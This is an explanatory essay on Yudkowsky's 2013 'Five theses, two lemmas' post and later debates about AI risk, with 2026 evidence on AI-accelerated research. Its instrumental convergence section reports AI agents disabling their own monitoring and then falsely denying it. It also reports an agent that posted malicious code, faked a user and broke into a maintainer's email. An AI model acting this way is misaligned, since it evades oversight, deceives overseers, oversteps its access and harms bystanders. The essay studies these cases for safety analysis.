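# Yudkowsky's "Five theses, two lemmas" (2013) and how MIRI's views have changed since

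## What the 2013 post says and how its argument is built

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger of AI systems smarter than people. On 5 May 2013 it published *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, a blog post of just over a thousand words by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, Yudkowsky tried to derive MIRI's whole strategy from a few factual claims about AI.

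The post opens with its conclusion. Yudkowsky's main worry about self-improving AI was that nobody knew how to build one that could rewrite its own program and still have preferences its makers knew and could rely on to stay the same. He worried less that bad people might build it before good people did. If nobody knows how to build such an AI safely, keeping the technology from ill-intentioned people doesn't solve the problem, and research matters more. In 2013 Yudkowsky still hoped that a careful project could solve the problem first. MIRI now wants AI development to stop altogether until somebody has solved it.

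Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making such an AI safe. (A short profile by MIRI (2014) omits this change and gives safe AI as the founding premise.) From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mainly built a community. Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI led to the website LessWrong, and the institute ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. It took its present name in January 2013. In April, three weeks before the post, MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less outreach and put its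 research effort into the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its name for a stably self-improving AI with humane values. One reason was that strategic arguments about AI made little headway among academics, who might not share the assumptions that the May post collects, such as the fragility of value and the orthogonality thesis.

### The five theses

Yudkowsky presented the theses as answers to purely factual questions, with no claim about what anyone ought to do. Most of them lean on a picture of an agent from decision theory. The agent has a utility function, $U$, a rule that gives every outcome a score. It also has beliefs about how likely each outcome is if it takes a given action. It then takes the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

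$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

On this picture intelligence lies in the probabilities and in the search for good actions, and what the agent wants lies in $U$.

The intelligence explosion thesis is that a sufficiently smart AI could quickly gain ability, by improving its own algorithms or by buying or stealing server time, and could use each gain to make more. Yudkowsky added that the AI would reach very high levels of intelligence before it ran out of quick ways to improve.

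The orthogonality thesis is that a possible mind can combine almost any set of preferences with great computing power and instrumental rationality, which is skill at choosing means to one's ends. Yudkowsky's stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI that always picks whatever it expects to lead to the most paperclips. For the thesis, he cited Bostrom (2012), an Oxford philosopher who described intelligence and final goals, with some caveats, as two axes along which artificial minds can vary freely.

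Yudkowsky's third claim is that most final goals lead to some of the same instrumental goals, which an agent pursues for the sake of something else. Anyone who wants a galaxy full of happy beings needs matter and energy, and so does the paperclip maximiser. An AI could therefore harm people without disliking them, because "you are made of atoms it can use for something else." Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions, since orthogonality implies that an agent can also have final preferences that rule out a particular act. An AI that loved people, for example, would not want to take them apart.

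Yudkowsky stated the complexity of value thesis in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity. He claimed that human preferences have high complexity even after idealisation, for instance in reflective equilibrium, the state people would reach if they examined how they make judgments and resolved the conflicts. He concluded that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing people find worthwhile, since it would be unlikely to end up wanting a diverse civilisation of beings with interesting lives by chance.

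The last thesis, fragility of value, holds that a goal system that is 90% right does not deliver 90% of the value, just as dialing nine out of ten digits correctly does not connect a caller to someone 90% similar to the person they wanted. Yudkowsky imagined an alien species that shares almost all human values but is much harder to bore. It might spend most of its computing power replaying a single best experience over and over, with tiny variations. He thought value has several dimensions like boredom, and that losing any one of them would remove almost all value from the future. He therefore treated Friendliness as a threshold that a project either meets or misses, with little to gain from successive 10% improvements.

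### The lemmas and the strategy

In mathematics, a lemma is a proved result used to prove a larger one. Yudkowsky used the word more loosely, writing only that the theses "seem to imply" his two lemmas.

Yudkowsky's first lemma, indirect normativity, is that if programmers give a self-improving AI a collection of goals, the outcome will be bad however good the goals sound. For example, an AI with the final goal of making people happy would turn their pleasure centres up to the maximum. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for the alternative, in which the AI works out the right thing to do. It would model how human beings make decisions and then idealise the result, for example by asking what they would want if they knew everything the AI knew and understood their own thinking.

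The other lemma is the "large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness". Yudkowsky argued that people can build a Friendly AI, but that they need a lot of work and cleverness to get its goals right. He thought it was probably more important that the rest of the system be clean enough for those goals to survive a billion successive self-modifications. An AI smart enough to modify itself cleanly will tend to do so anyway, but an intelligence explosion might start with something much cruder, such as a program that rewrites itself by genetic algorithms (random variation and selection) and does not preserve its preferences. The makers of a Friendly AI may therefore need a system that is better at self-modification than the minimum that sets off an explosion.

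Yudkowsky concluded from this that work on indirect normativity and stable self-improvement should start as early as possible, because basic research is slow and nobody could yet describe how to do either even with infinite computing power. He also concluded that there needs to be a Friendly AI project with some advantage over its competitors, so that it finishes before a sloppier project does. He guessed that the smartest researchers would matter more to that advantage than giant supercomputers.

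### Which claim supports which

Yudkowsky did not lay out how all his claims support one another, but his remarks are enough to reconstruct most of the inferences. He wrote explicitly that indirect normativity is the way to deal with complexity and fragility, and the argument for it needs both. If value were complex but robust, a long but incomplete list of good things might be good enough. If it were fragile but simple, programmers could specify it exactly.

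The extra difficulty comes mainly from the intelligence explosion together with the need for stable goals. It is "bounded" because of orthogonality. If almost any preferences can go with high intelligence, good ones can too, so the task has a solution. Orthogonality therefore allows both the paperclip maximiser and the Friendly AI, but it doesn't help estimate which one engineers are more likely to build. The remark about random utility functions doesn't settle that either, because engineers don't pick goals at random. The argument needs the lemmas to show that well-meant and deliberate choices also go wrong.

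The thesis of convergent instrumental goals explains why an AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous to people and not merely useless, though neither lemma mentions it by name.

The argument from the lemmas to the strategy is shorter. If both tasks are foundational and basic research takes a long time, the work should start early, even for someone with no firm view of when AI will arrive. MIRI had roughly that uncertainty about timing. Muehlhauser, its executive director, wrote in the *MIRI May Newsletter* that it was unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, and equally unreasonable to be 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. The post also calls for a project with a head start, because if a safe system needs more work than an unsafe one, careless projects will tend to finish first. Yudkowsky thought casual altruism would not make up the difference.

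The lemmas also bear on the opening claim about good and bad actors. If two projects both succeeded at indirect normativity and one had researchers who were 20% nicer, Yudkowsky hoped the results would be of about equal value, because each AI would work from idealised human judgement and not from its makers' own lists of values. If both projects failed, the nicer team's kindness would not save it. In both cases the method matters more than the motives, at least among people whose intentions are basically good. Someone who could aim an AI reliably and wanted to do harm would be a different case, and Yudkowsky's only reply is that nobody could aim one in 2013.

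Yudkowsky asserted these claims with vivid illustrations and references, but argued for them elsewhere. The references are uneven. For the intelligence explosion he cited the philosopher David Chalmers as well as MIRI's own work, and for orthogonality and convergent goals he pointed to Bostrom and others. For the fragility of value he cited only himself, and for the lemmas only himself and a paper that Muehlhauser co-wrote. This is normal in a summary for sympathetic readers, but the word "lemma" suggests a proof, and the post doesn't give one.

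### The version with four theses

Yudkowsky (2013) divided the argument differently in a companion text, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report on how fast an AI could improve itself. It summed up the same debate in four theses, with no separate entry for fragility: intelligence explosion, orthogonality, complexity of value and instrumental convergence. Part of the fragility thesis appears under complexity, where he wrote that an AI must have complex information in its utility function to bring about valuable outcomes, and that no compressed principle will do. He did not repeat the stronger claim that leaving out a single dimension can mean losing nearly everything. MIRI first released the report on 29 April 2013, six days before the post (*“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released*, 2013), but Yudkowsky last modified it on 13 September, so comparing the two texts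 cannot settle whether he added fragility for the post or merged it into complexity afterwards.

The four-thesis version also contains a premise that the post lacks. Yudkowsky wrote there that if an AI can grow fast enough, people are unlikely to succeed in the long run by reacting to it, restraining it or punishing it, and that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI may largely decide the future. The post needs a premise like this, because without one, someone could notice and correct a bad list of goals, and coming second to a sloppy project need not be a disaster. *Four Background Claims*, MIRI's 2015 restatement of its premises, makes the related claim that highly intelligent AI would shape the future. It describes this claim as the most uncertain of the four, because it depends on whether an AI could gain a decisive technological or strategic advantage, though the author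 still expected the answer to be a clear yes.

Instrumental convergence is broader in the technical report too. Besides matter and energy, Yudkowsky listed avoiding code changes that would alter an agent's future preferences. An agent that wants paperclips expects fewer of them if it stops wanting them. This explains the post's remark, which it leaves unexplained, that an AI smart enough for clean self-modification will tend to practise it.

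The post also makes stronger claims than the report. The post says the explosion "will hit very high levels of intelligence". The report says only that an AI "can potentially" grow fast by human standards, and it treats the size of the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem. Yudkowsky wrote some ninety pages to pose that problem, and he cited them in support of the thesis. The report's joint conclusion, also more modest, is that a very great deal depends on whether people can build a self-improving AI with stable, specifiable preferences and can transfer human values into it. This is a claim about stakes, so a reader could accept it and still think both problems fairly easy, which only the post's lemmas rule out.

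### "AGI Ruin" and what it means for a thesis to hold

The main text for comparison is *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which Yudkowsky (2022) published on LessWrong on 5 June 2022. Its tone is much angrier than that of the 2013 post. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The list has 43 numbered points in three sections. In Section A (points 1 to 9), Yudkowsky argued that the problem is lethal and that people must solve it on the first critical try. Section B (10 to 36) covers the technical difficulties of alignment, mostly with the machine-learning methods of the time. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. In Section C (37 to 43), he criticized the field of AI safety, which he thought was making no real progress.

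The preamble also contains three points numbered −3 to −1. In the first, Yudkowsky assumed that readers already knew what orthogonality and instrumental convergence were and why they were true, and sent anyone who did not to a different introduction. In the second, he said he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This was a lower bar for success than in 2013, when the goal was a future that keeps nearly all of its value. In the third, he said that none of the difficulties was impossible to solve in principle. He thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years ahead could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, which is another form of the earlier "bounded" claim.

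Yudkowsky's list may omit a thesis he still held. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, by another writer who shares his pessimism, was written as a separate post because Yudkowsky's list stresses specific open technical problems over "the basics".

Whether the five theses have held can mean whether MIRI still asserts them or whether the evidence supports them. Answering the first question requires reading what MIRI's people have written since, but one person's view may not be MIRI's. Muehlhauser presented the 2013 post to supporters as a summary of MIRI's research mission, whereas "AGI Ruin" is a personal list, and MIRI said in 2024 that its staff had differed in how much hope they placed in technical work. On the second question, MIRI's continued confidence is weak evidence. Yudkowsky took orthogonality as known in 2022, which shows that he believed it but adds no new support for it.

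The claims also differ in what would count as evidence for or against them. The LessWrong article *Orthogonality Thesis* explains that orthogonality is a claim about which designs are possible, not about what any researcher will want to build. How well a particular AI behaves therefore neither refutes it nor does much to confirm it. The intelligence explosion is a forecast, so events can count against it. Complexity of value refers to a quantity that no general procedure can compute, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as how well AI systems learn human values from examples.

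## Intelligence explosion, orthogonality and instrumental goals

### The intelligence explosion

In the 2013 post on MIRI's blog, Yudkowsky called the gains that drive an intelligence explosion "large, reinvestable cognitive returns". An AI that improves itself, for instance by finding a faster algorithm, gets better at solving problems and can use that extra ability to look for the next improvement. People have only ever done this indirectly. In his technical report of the same year, he pointed out that nobody could use the gains from farming, science or computers to get a bigger brain or faster neurons.

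The speed of the process depends on the size of the returns. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 new ones. A few of those were delayed, so the neutron level doubled only every two minutes, and the team could shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same ratio, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky wanted to show that Fermi understood his materials well enough to do the calculation beforehand, while nobody understood minds that well. He did not offer the example as evidence about AI.

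An illustration with invented numbers shows how much the returns matter. Suppose an AI's first doubling of ability takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes $r$ times as long as the one before. The first $n$ doublings then take

$$T_n = 12\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) \text{ months.}$$

With $r = 0.8$ the doublings take 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on, and all of them fit within $12/(1-0.8) = 60$ months. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take about 54 months. With $r = 1$ growth is exponential and the same gain takes ten years. With $r = 1.25$ growth slows down and the gain takes 33 years. Nothing real can double infinitely often, so some limit would end the growth in the first case, but Yudkowsky claimed that an AI would reach very high levels before it met one. The starting speed also matters, because if the first doubling took a week, even $r = 1$ would leave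 people little time to react.

The most serious reason to doubt the thesis is diminishing returns. In many problems in computer science, each equal step in performance requires several times more computing power than the last. If improving an AI is like that, the gains shrink and the process stalls. Yudkowsky raised this argument himself and answered it with an example from human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this version of the reply incredibly oversimplified, and it shows at most that evolution did not run into steep diminishing returns over that range. Engineers might still run into them once they have used up the easy improvements.

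### The dispute over speed

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the thesis, nicknamed "foom", in a long series of blog posts. Hanson also expected fast growth, and had predicted that machine intelligence would make the world economy double in somewhere between a month and a year. But he objected to the idea that one AI project could outgrow everybody else. In his view, better performance comes mostly from many small improvements, which different firms find and then copy or sell, so one AI working on itself would add little to what the whole economy was already doing. Yudkowsky replied that this pattern comes from agents who can't redesign their own brains. If Hanson is right, the first project to succeed gains no decisive lead, and there is much less reason to follow the 2013 advice to finish first.

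By 2022 Yudkowsky relied less on self-improvement. In point 1 of "AGI Ruin" he argued that AI is not limited to human ability, because AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. It did this through ordinary training, without rewriting its own program. In point 2 he argued that a sufficiently capable AI could become independent of human infrastructure through almost any channel to the outside world, for example by emailing DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order. In point 3 he gave five examples of an AI at a dangerous level. In two of them the AI improves itself or builds something smarter, and in the other three it can already design nanotechnology or manipulate people. In point 15 he wrote that fast gains in ability "seem likely", citing the precedent of humans, who went from farming to modern technology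 very quickly by evolutionary standards without any change in brain design. Most of the 2022 argument would hold even if the intelligence explosion were refuted, which is not true of much of the 2013 argument.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, replied two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that AI could go from doing a tiny part of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years, but disagreed that being "smart enough to improve itself" marks a threshold. He expected AI systems to do research much as people do and to get better at it gradually, so they would make superhuman contributions in other fields before any extremely fast self-improvement began. He thought Yudkowsky put these in the opposite order without much justification.

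In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviewed Christiano again on this question on 16 November 2026, shortly after Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. By a takeover he means that AI systems are in control and an ordinary person could no more stop them than stop the US military, as he explained in lectures in Toronto (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he changed his view partly because OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

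Christiano has moved towards Yudkowsky's view of how dangerous the next few years are, but not much towards his view of the mechanism. Christiano's main short-term worry is that companies increasingly automate AI development and so apply far more labour to it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). This is a faster version of the process he described in 2022. The mathematics also fits his order of events better than Yudkowsky's, since it arrived before anyone had seen an AI improve itself explosively.

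### Evidence from 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures models' "time horizons". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. In March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months.

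A falling doubling time looks like $r < 1$ in the illustration above, but hours of task length are not units of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks of 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Correcting for this makes the early progress less impressive but does not remove the recent speed-up. The bigger difficulty is identifying the cause, because more chips, money and people would also shorten the doubling time, even if AI contributed nothing to its own improvement.

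Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The 26% is a share of work, not a measure of speed. If it were a share of working time, and Claude finished its part instantly while everything else went on as before, the whole would run only $1/(1-0.26) \approx 1.35$ times as fast. Claude also speeds up the work that people lead, so the true effect could be larger.

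METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring the feedback itself. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI probably caused more than half of this speedup, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation.

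Even if the estimate is right, a doubled pace is not yet an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback into three steps. Better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. An explosion requires the whole loop to be strong enough that progress keeps accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power. Davidson thought METR's findings made the first step look much stronger than he had believed. On the second step, they ruled out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments cancels any gain in labour, but the shortage could still limit progress later. He came to think early automation of AI research much more likely, but an explosion only moderately more likely. He also expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even if no further acceleration follows,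 and he doubts society could cope with that.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested the first step on a small scale. Researchers randomly gave participants either an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Fable 5, and eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is the kind of return Yudkowsky had in mind, though on one task with an easily measured result.

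The returns look smaller on less tidy work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its own employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with data on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR (2026) thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

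The main open question about the thesis in late 2026 is whether choosing what to work on will stay hard to automate. If it does, people remain the bottleneck and the self-improvement loop weakens. Informed people disagree about this less than the tone of the debate suggests. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked two forecasters how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, the more sceptical, said about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo said more than 50%.

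### Orthogonality

The case for orthogonality does not depend on forecasts. It starts from a machine that accurately answers one kind of question: how many paperclips will exist if someone takes a given action? The answers are ordinary facts about the world, and a good enough scientist who cared nothing for paperclips could work them out for a fee. Now connect the machine to a robot with the rule that the robot carries out whichever action gets the highest number:

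$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}[\text{paperclips} \mid a]$$

The combined system acts as a paperclip maximiser, and it is as capable as the predictor inside it. A builder who wanted diamonds or happy children would only have to change the quantity in the brackets. Stuart Armstrong, whose 2013 paper the post cites, argued that anyone who denies the thesis must also deny that people could build such question-answering machines.

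Yudkowsky wrote "almost any" set of preferences because there are exceptions. For example, a mind that wants only to be stupid will soon make itself less intelligent. The construction also assumes that the machine can compare all its options, but a real machine has to choose which ones to consider. Defenders reply that a good search method works about equally well for different goals. This seems right for goals where the machine can measure its progress, such as making paperclips, but less obvious for vague goals.

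In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon criticize how the orthogonality thesis is combined with the others. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching given goals, from general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. Orthogonality is plausible for the first kind, but they argue that an AI would need the second to outgrow human control, and that a mind able to ask whether its goals are worth having might stop wanting paperclips. They conclude that the argument for catastrophe is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses.

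One reply is that the paperclip machine's predictor could work out what a thoughtful philosopher would conclude about paperclips, and use the answer to predict or persuade philosophers, without the answer changing the robot's goal. In this design, understanding an argument about goals is separate from being motivated by it. The main question is whether the two would also be separate in every mind able to outwit humanity. Müller and Cannon need to show why they could not be, and orthogonality otherwise survives as a claim about what is possible.

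The orthogonality thesis gives much less guidance about the minds that people actually make. AI companies train neural networks on human text and then on graded tasks, rather than writing in a goal such as making paperclips, and this training may tie abilities and values together. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on some 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. In about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model did things like give malicious advice or write that AI should enslave people. A capable model can thus come to behave badly, as orthogonality allows. But one narrow change shifted many apparent values at once, so values in trained networks do not vary independently of each other.

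In point 21 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky added an argument for why training may instil the wrong goal. He wrote that when a system has a false belief, reality "hits back" at its wrong predictions and training corrects it, but nothing comparable corrects a goal that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. This is an empirical claim that orthogonality alone does not support.

The orthogonality thesis has gained a prominent supporter outside MIRI in Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he and his colleagues had long assumed smarter networks would be a good thing (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He now regards being intelligent and wanting what people want as very different things. Yudkowsky changed his mind in the same way around 2003.

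### Instrumental convergence

The post's third thesis goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that even a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off and try to acquire more computing power, because both would help it win. He called such tendencies drives, meaning that they appear unless designers counteract them. Bostrom (2012) listed five intermediate goals that would serve a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, getting smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources.

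The core argument for convergent instrumental goals is that an agent with more options can always do at least as well by its own standards, since it can ignore the extra ones. This holds only if gaining those options has no downside. Taking resources from people requires effort and risks retaliation, so a weak agent with odd goals may do better by trading and keeping its promises. The thesis therefore becomes more worrying as an AI becomes more powerful relative to everyone else.

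Yudkowsky made an exception for an AI that does care about people. He kept it in point 2 of "AGI Ruin" (2022), which describes how a powerful AI would kill everyone "if it didn't want to not do that". The thesis is therefore about most possible goals, and using it to predict what real systems will do also requires a view about which goals they will have.

Several researchers have tried to define "most possible goals" mathematically. As a simple example, suppose an agent can choose between a door that leads to one outcome and a door that leads to a choice of three. If its scores for the four outcomes are random and independent, its favourite is behind the second door three times out of four. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues generalised this by proving that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most reward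 functions keeps more options open. The theorem is about perfect agents with random goals, which trained models are not.

J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) used similar tools in *Instrumental Divergence* and reached a more sceptical conclusion. He found that rational agents with randomly selected desires lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and give them more choices later. He found no general bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list, and concluded that these tendencies are weak support at best for a prediction of catastrophe. Christian Tarsney (2025) defended part of the thesis in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* He agreed that power is useful for many goals, but argued that it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. This is less of a problem when the agent has a good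 chance of gaining near-absolute power, the case that worried Yudkowsky. Tarsney's result seems the fairest summary of the formal work so far, and it implies that today's much weaker AI systems are a poor test of the thesis.

But they are the only test available, and they produced some suggestive cases in 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents in which its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had misbehaved. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. Christiano, as reported by Field, described a similar case from a test of a Claude agent by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to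 his account, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer stood in the way, it created a fake user to argue that the code was acceptable and broke into the maintainer's email.

Removing oversight and gaining access are the sort of intermediate goals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. OpenAI suggested a milder explanation for its monitoring cases, "benign" over-persistence, in which agents trained with rewards for finishing tasks push through obstacles they should respect, but it admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. An agent may also have misjudged what its instructions allowed, although that would not explain the false denial well.

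Over-persistence partly fits the instrumental convergence thesis, since an agent that removes whatever blocks its task is pursuing an instrumental goal. But the thesis predicts that agents with quite different final goals will seek lasting power and resources, and habitually overriding obstacles to finish one task is not enough to show that. An agent that gathered money or access well beyond what its task needed would be stronger evidence, and neither the monitoring cases nor the GitHub case shows this. The incidents also come from companies and testers who were looking for failures, so they don't show how often agents behave this way.

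## Complexity and fragility of value

The orthogonality thesis allows for an AI with good goals, but it doesn't address how hard those goals are to get right. Yudkowsky used two further theses to argue that this is very hard. Complexity of value concerns how much information good goals contain, and fragility of value concerns how much damage a mistake in them does.

### Complexity

The complexity thesis is that the preferences an AI would need to do the right thing have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest program that outputs them is long. *Complexity of value*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment that Yudkowsky helped build, adds the condition that the AI can't fill gaps in these preferences by studying people after its makers finish it. This matters because instructions for learning what people value might be much shorter than the values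 themselves.

The main evidence that human values are complex is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, friendship, beauty, freedom, and adventure. These don't seem to reduce to one another. For example, a happiness maximiser with little power might promote freedom, because freer people are often happier, but a very powerful one would find it more efficient to keep brains in permanent bliss. A second argument is that fewer than one in 1,024 strings of bits can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few short programs to produce more of them, so an attempt to compress a given string will usually fail. But human values aren't a string picked at random, so this argument is weaker evidence than Frankena's list.

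Taken literally, the 2013 wording might be false. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and a short program could in principle simulate evolutionary histories until one produced a species like ours, then output that species' values. Arbital sets such programs aside because they would need absurd amounts of computing power and would create and discard billions of intelligent species. The claim that matters in practice is that no short description of human values is usable.

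The same article contrasts values with factual reasoning. Two simple rules, to prefer simpler hypotheses and to prefer those that fit the evidence, are very useful in any subject. Brains that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could later discover general relativity. If values have no similarly simple basis, an AI that does well on a varied set of moral problems may still fail on a new kind.

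### Fragility

The complexity and fragility theses don't imply each other. A photograph can be complex without being fragile, since it can take millions of bits to describe and still be recognisable after someone changes one pixel in a hundred. Yudkowsky's own example of fragility, a ten-digit phone number, is very simple. It contains only about 33 bits, but a caller who gets one digit wrong reaches a stranger.

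Human values could be both complex and fragile, and the Arbital article gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose an exact definition of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. An AI with 950 of them might produce none of the value instead of 95% of it, if the missing 50 bytes specify that somebody must be conscious to enjoy the happiness.

A phone number is an extreme case because one wrong digit makes it as useless as a random guess. In *Value is Fragile*, the 2009 essay that introduced the idea, Yudkowsky made the weaker claim that there is more than one dimension of value whose loss would ruin the future, but that "not every single blow will shatter all value." Besides boredom, his examples include a mind that only feels as if it has made discoveries or found love, and one that makes real discoveries but has no experiences.

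It also matters what "90% right" means. Suppose that value has ten components, each scored from 0 to 100%. The table compares three ways of combining the scores.

| Error | Average | Product | Phone number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component at 90%, the rest perfect | 99% | 90% | 0% |
| Every component at 90% | 90% | 35% | 0% |
| One component missing, the rest perfect | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Yudkowsky's 2009 examples belong in the bottom row. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objected that they show only that value is lost when a component is set to zero, and that this implies little about smaller errors. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet image generators trained on photographs of faces rarely leave out the nose, and their errors are usually small and spread across the whole picture.

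The aliens in MIRI's 2013 post are a partial answer to Grace, because they have some boredom, but much less than people do. Suppose the best possible experience is worth 10 points, many others are worth 9, and repeating an experience lowers its value by $b$ points. With $b = 2$, an agent moves on to something new, since a repeat is worth only 8. With $b = 0.5$, a repeat is worth 9.5, so the agent replays the best experience forever. A moderate change in one setting can therefore completely change the outcome. This holds only if the agent controls nearly everything and always takes the highest score, however small the margin.

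The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the general argument behind such cases in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). The argument is that a slightly wrong goal may agree with the right one in ordinary situations, but a very powerful optimiser searches far beyond these and may end up where the two goals have nothing to do with each other. Carlsmith points out that somebody still needs to explain when and why the goals stop agreeing. He also notes that the argument seems to prove too much, because people's values differ slightly too. Some of his friends would happily accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, so by Yudkowsky's standard they might count as paperclip maximisers.

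Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, is more favourable to fragility. In their toy model, value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value is $2^{-5}$, or about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, only about 7% of the roughly 0.48 scored by one of the best achievable futures. The model assumes that factors multiply, which is much of what the fragility thesis asserts, but Moorhouse and MacAskill also find it surprisingly hard to construct a plausible moral view on which great futures are easy to reach.

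Forethought measures a future's value by comparing it with gambles, which makes the claim about the aliens easier to judge. If the aliens' future has 1% of the value of the best future, then a 2% chance of the best future and a 98% chance of extinction is better than getting the aliens' future for certain. It is far from obvious that this gamble is better, though some people will accept it. The fragility thesis seems well supported if it means that a few missing components of value could ruin the future, but poorly supported if it means that anything short of a perfect match is nearly worthless.

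### From badly written goals to badly trained ones

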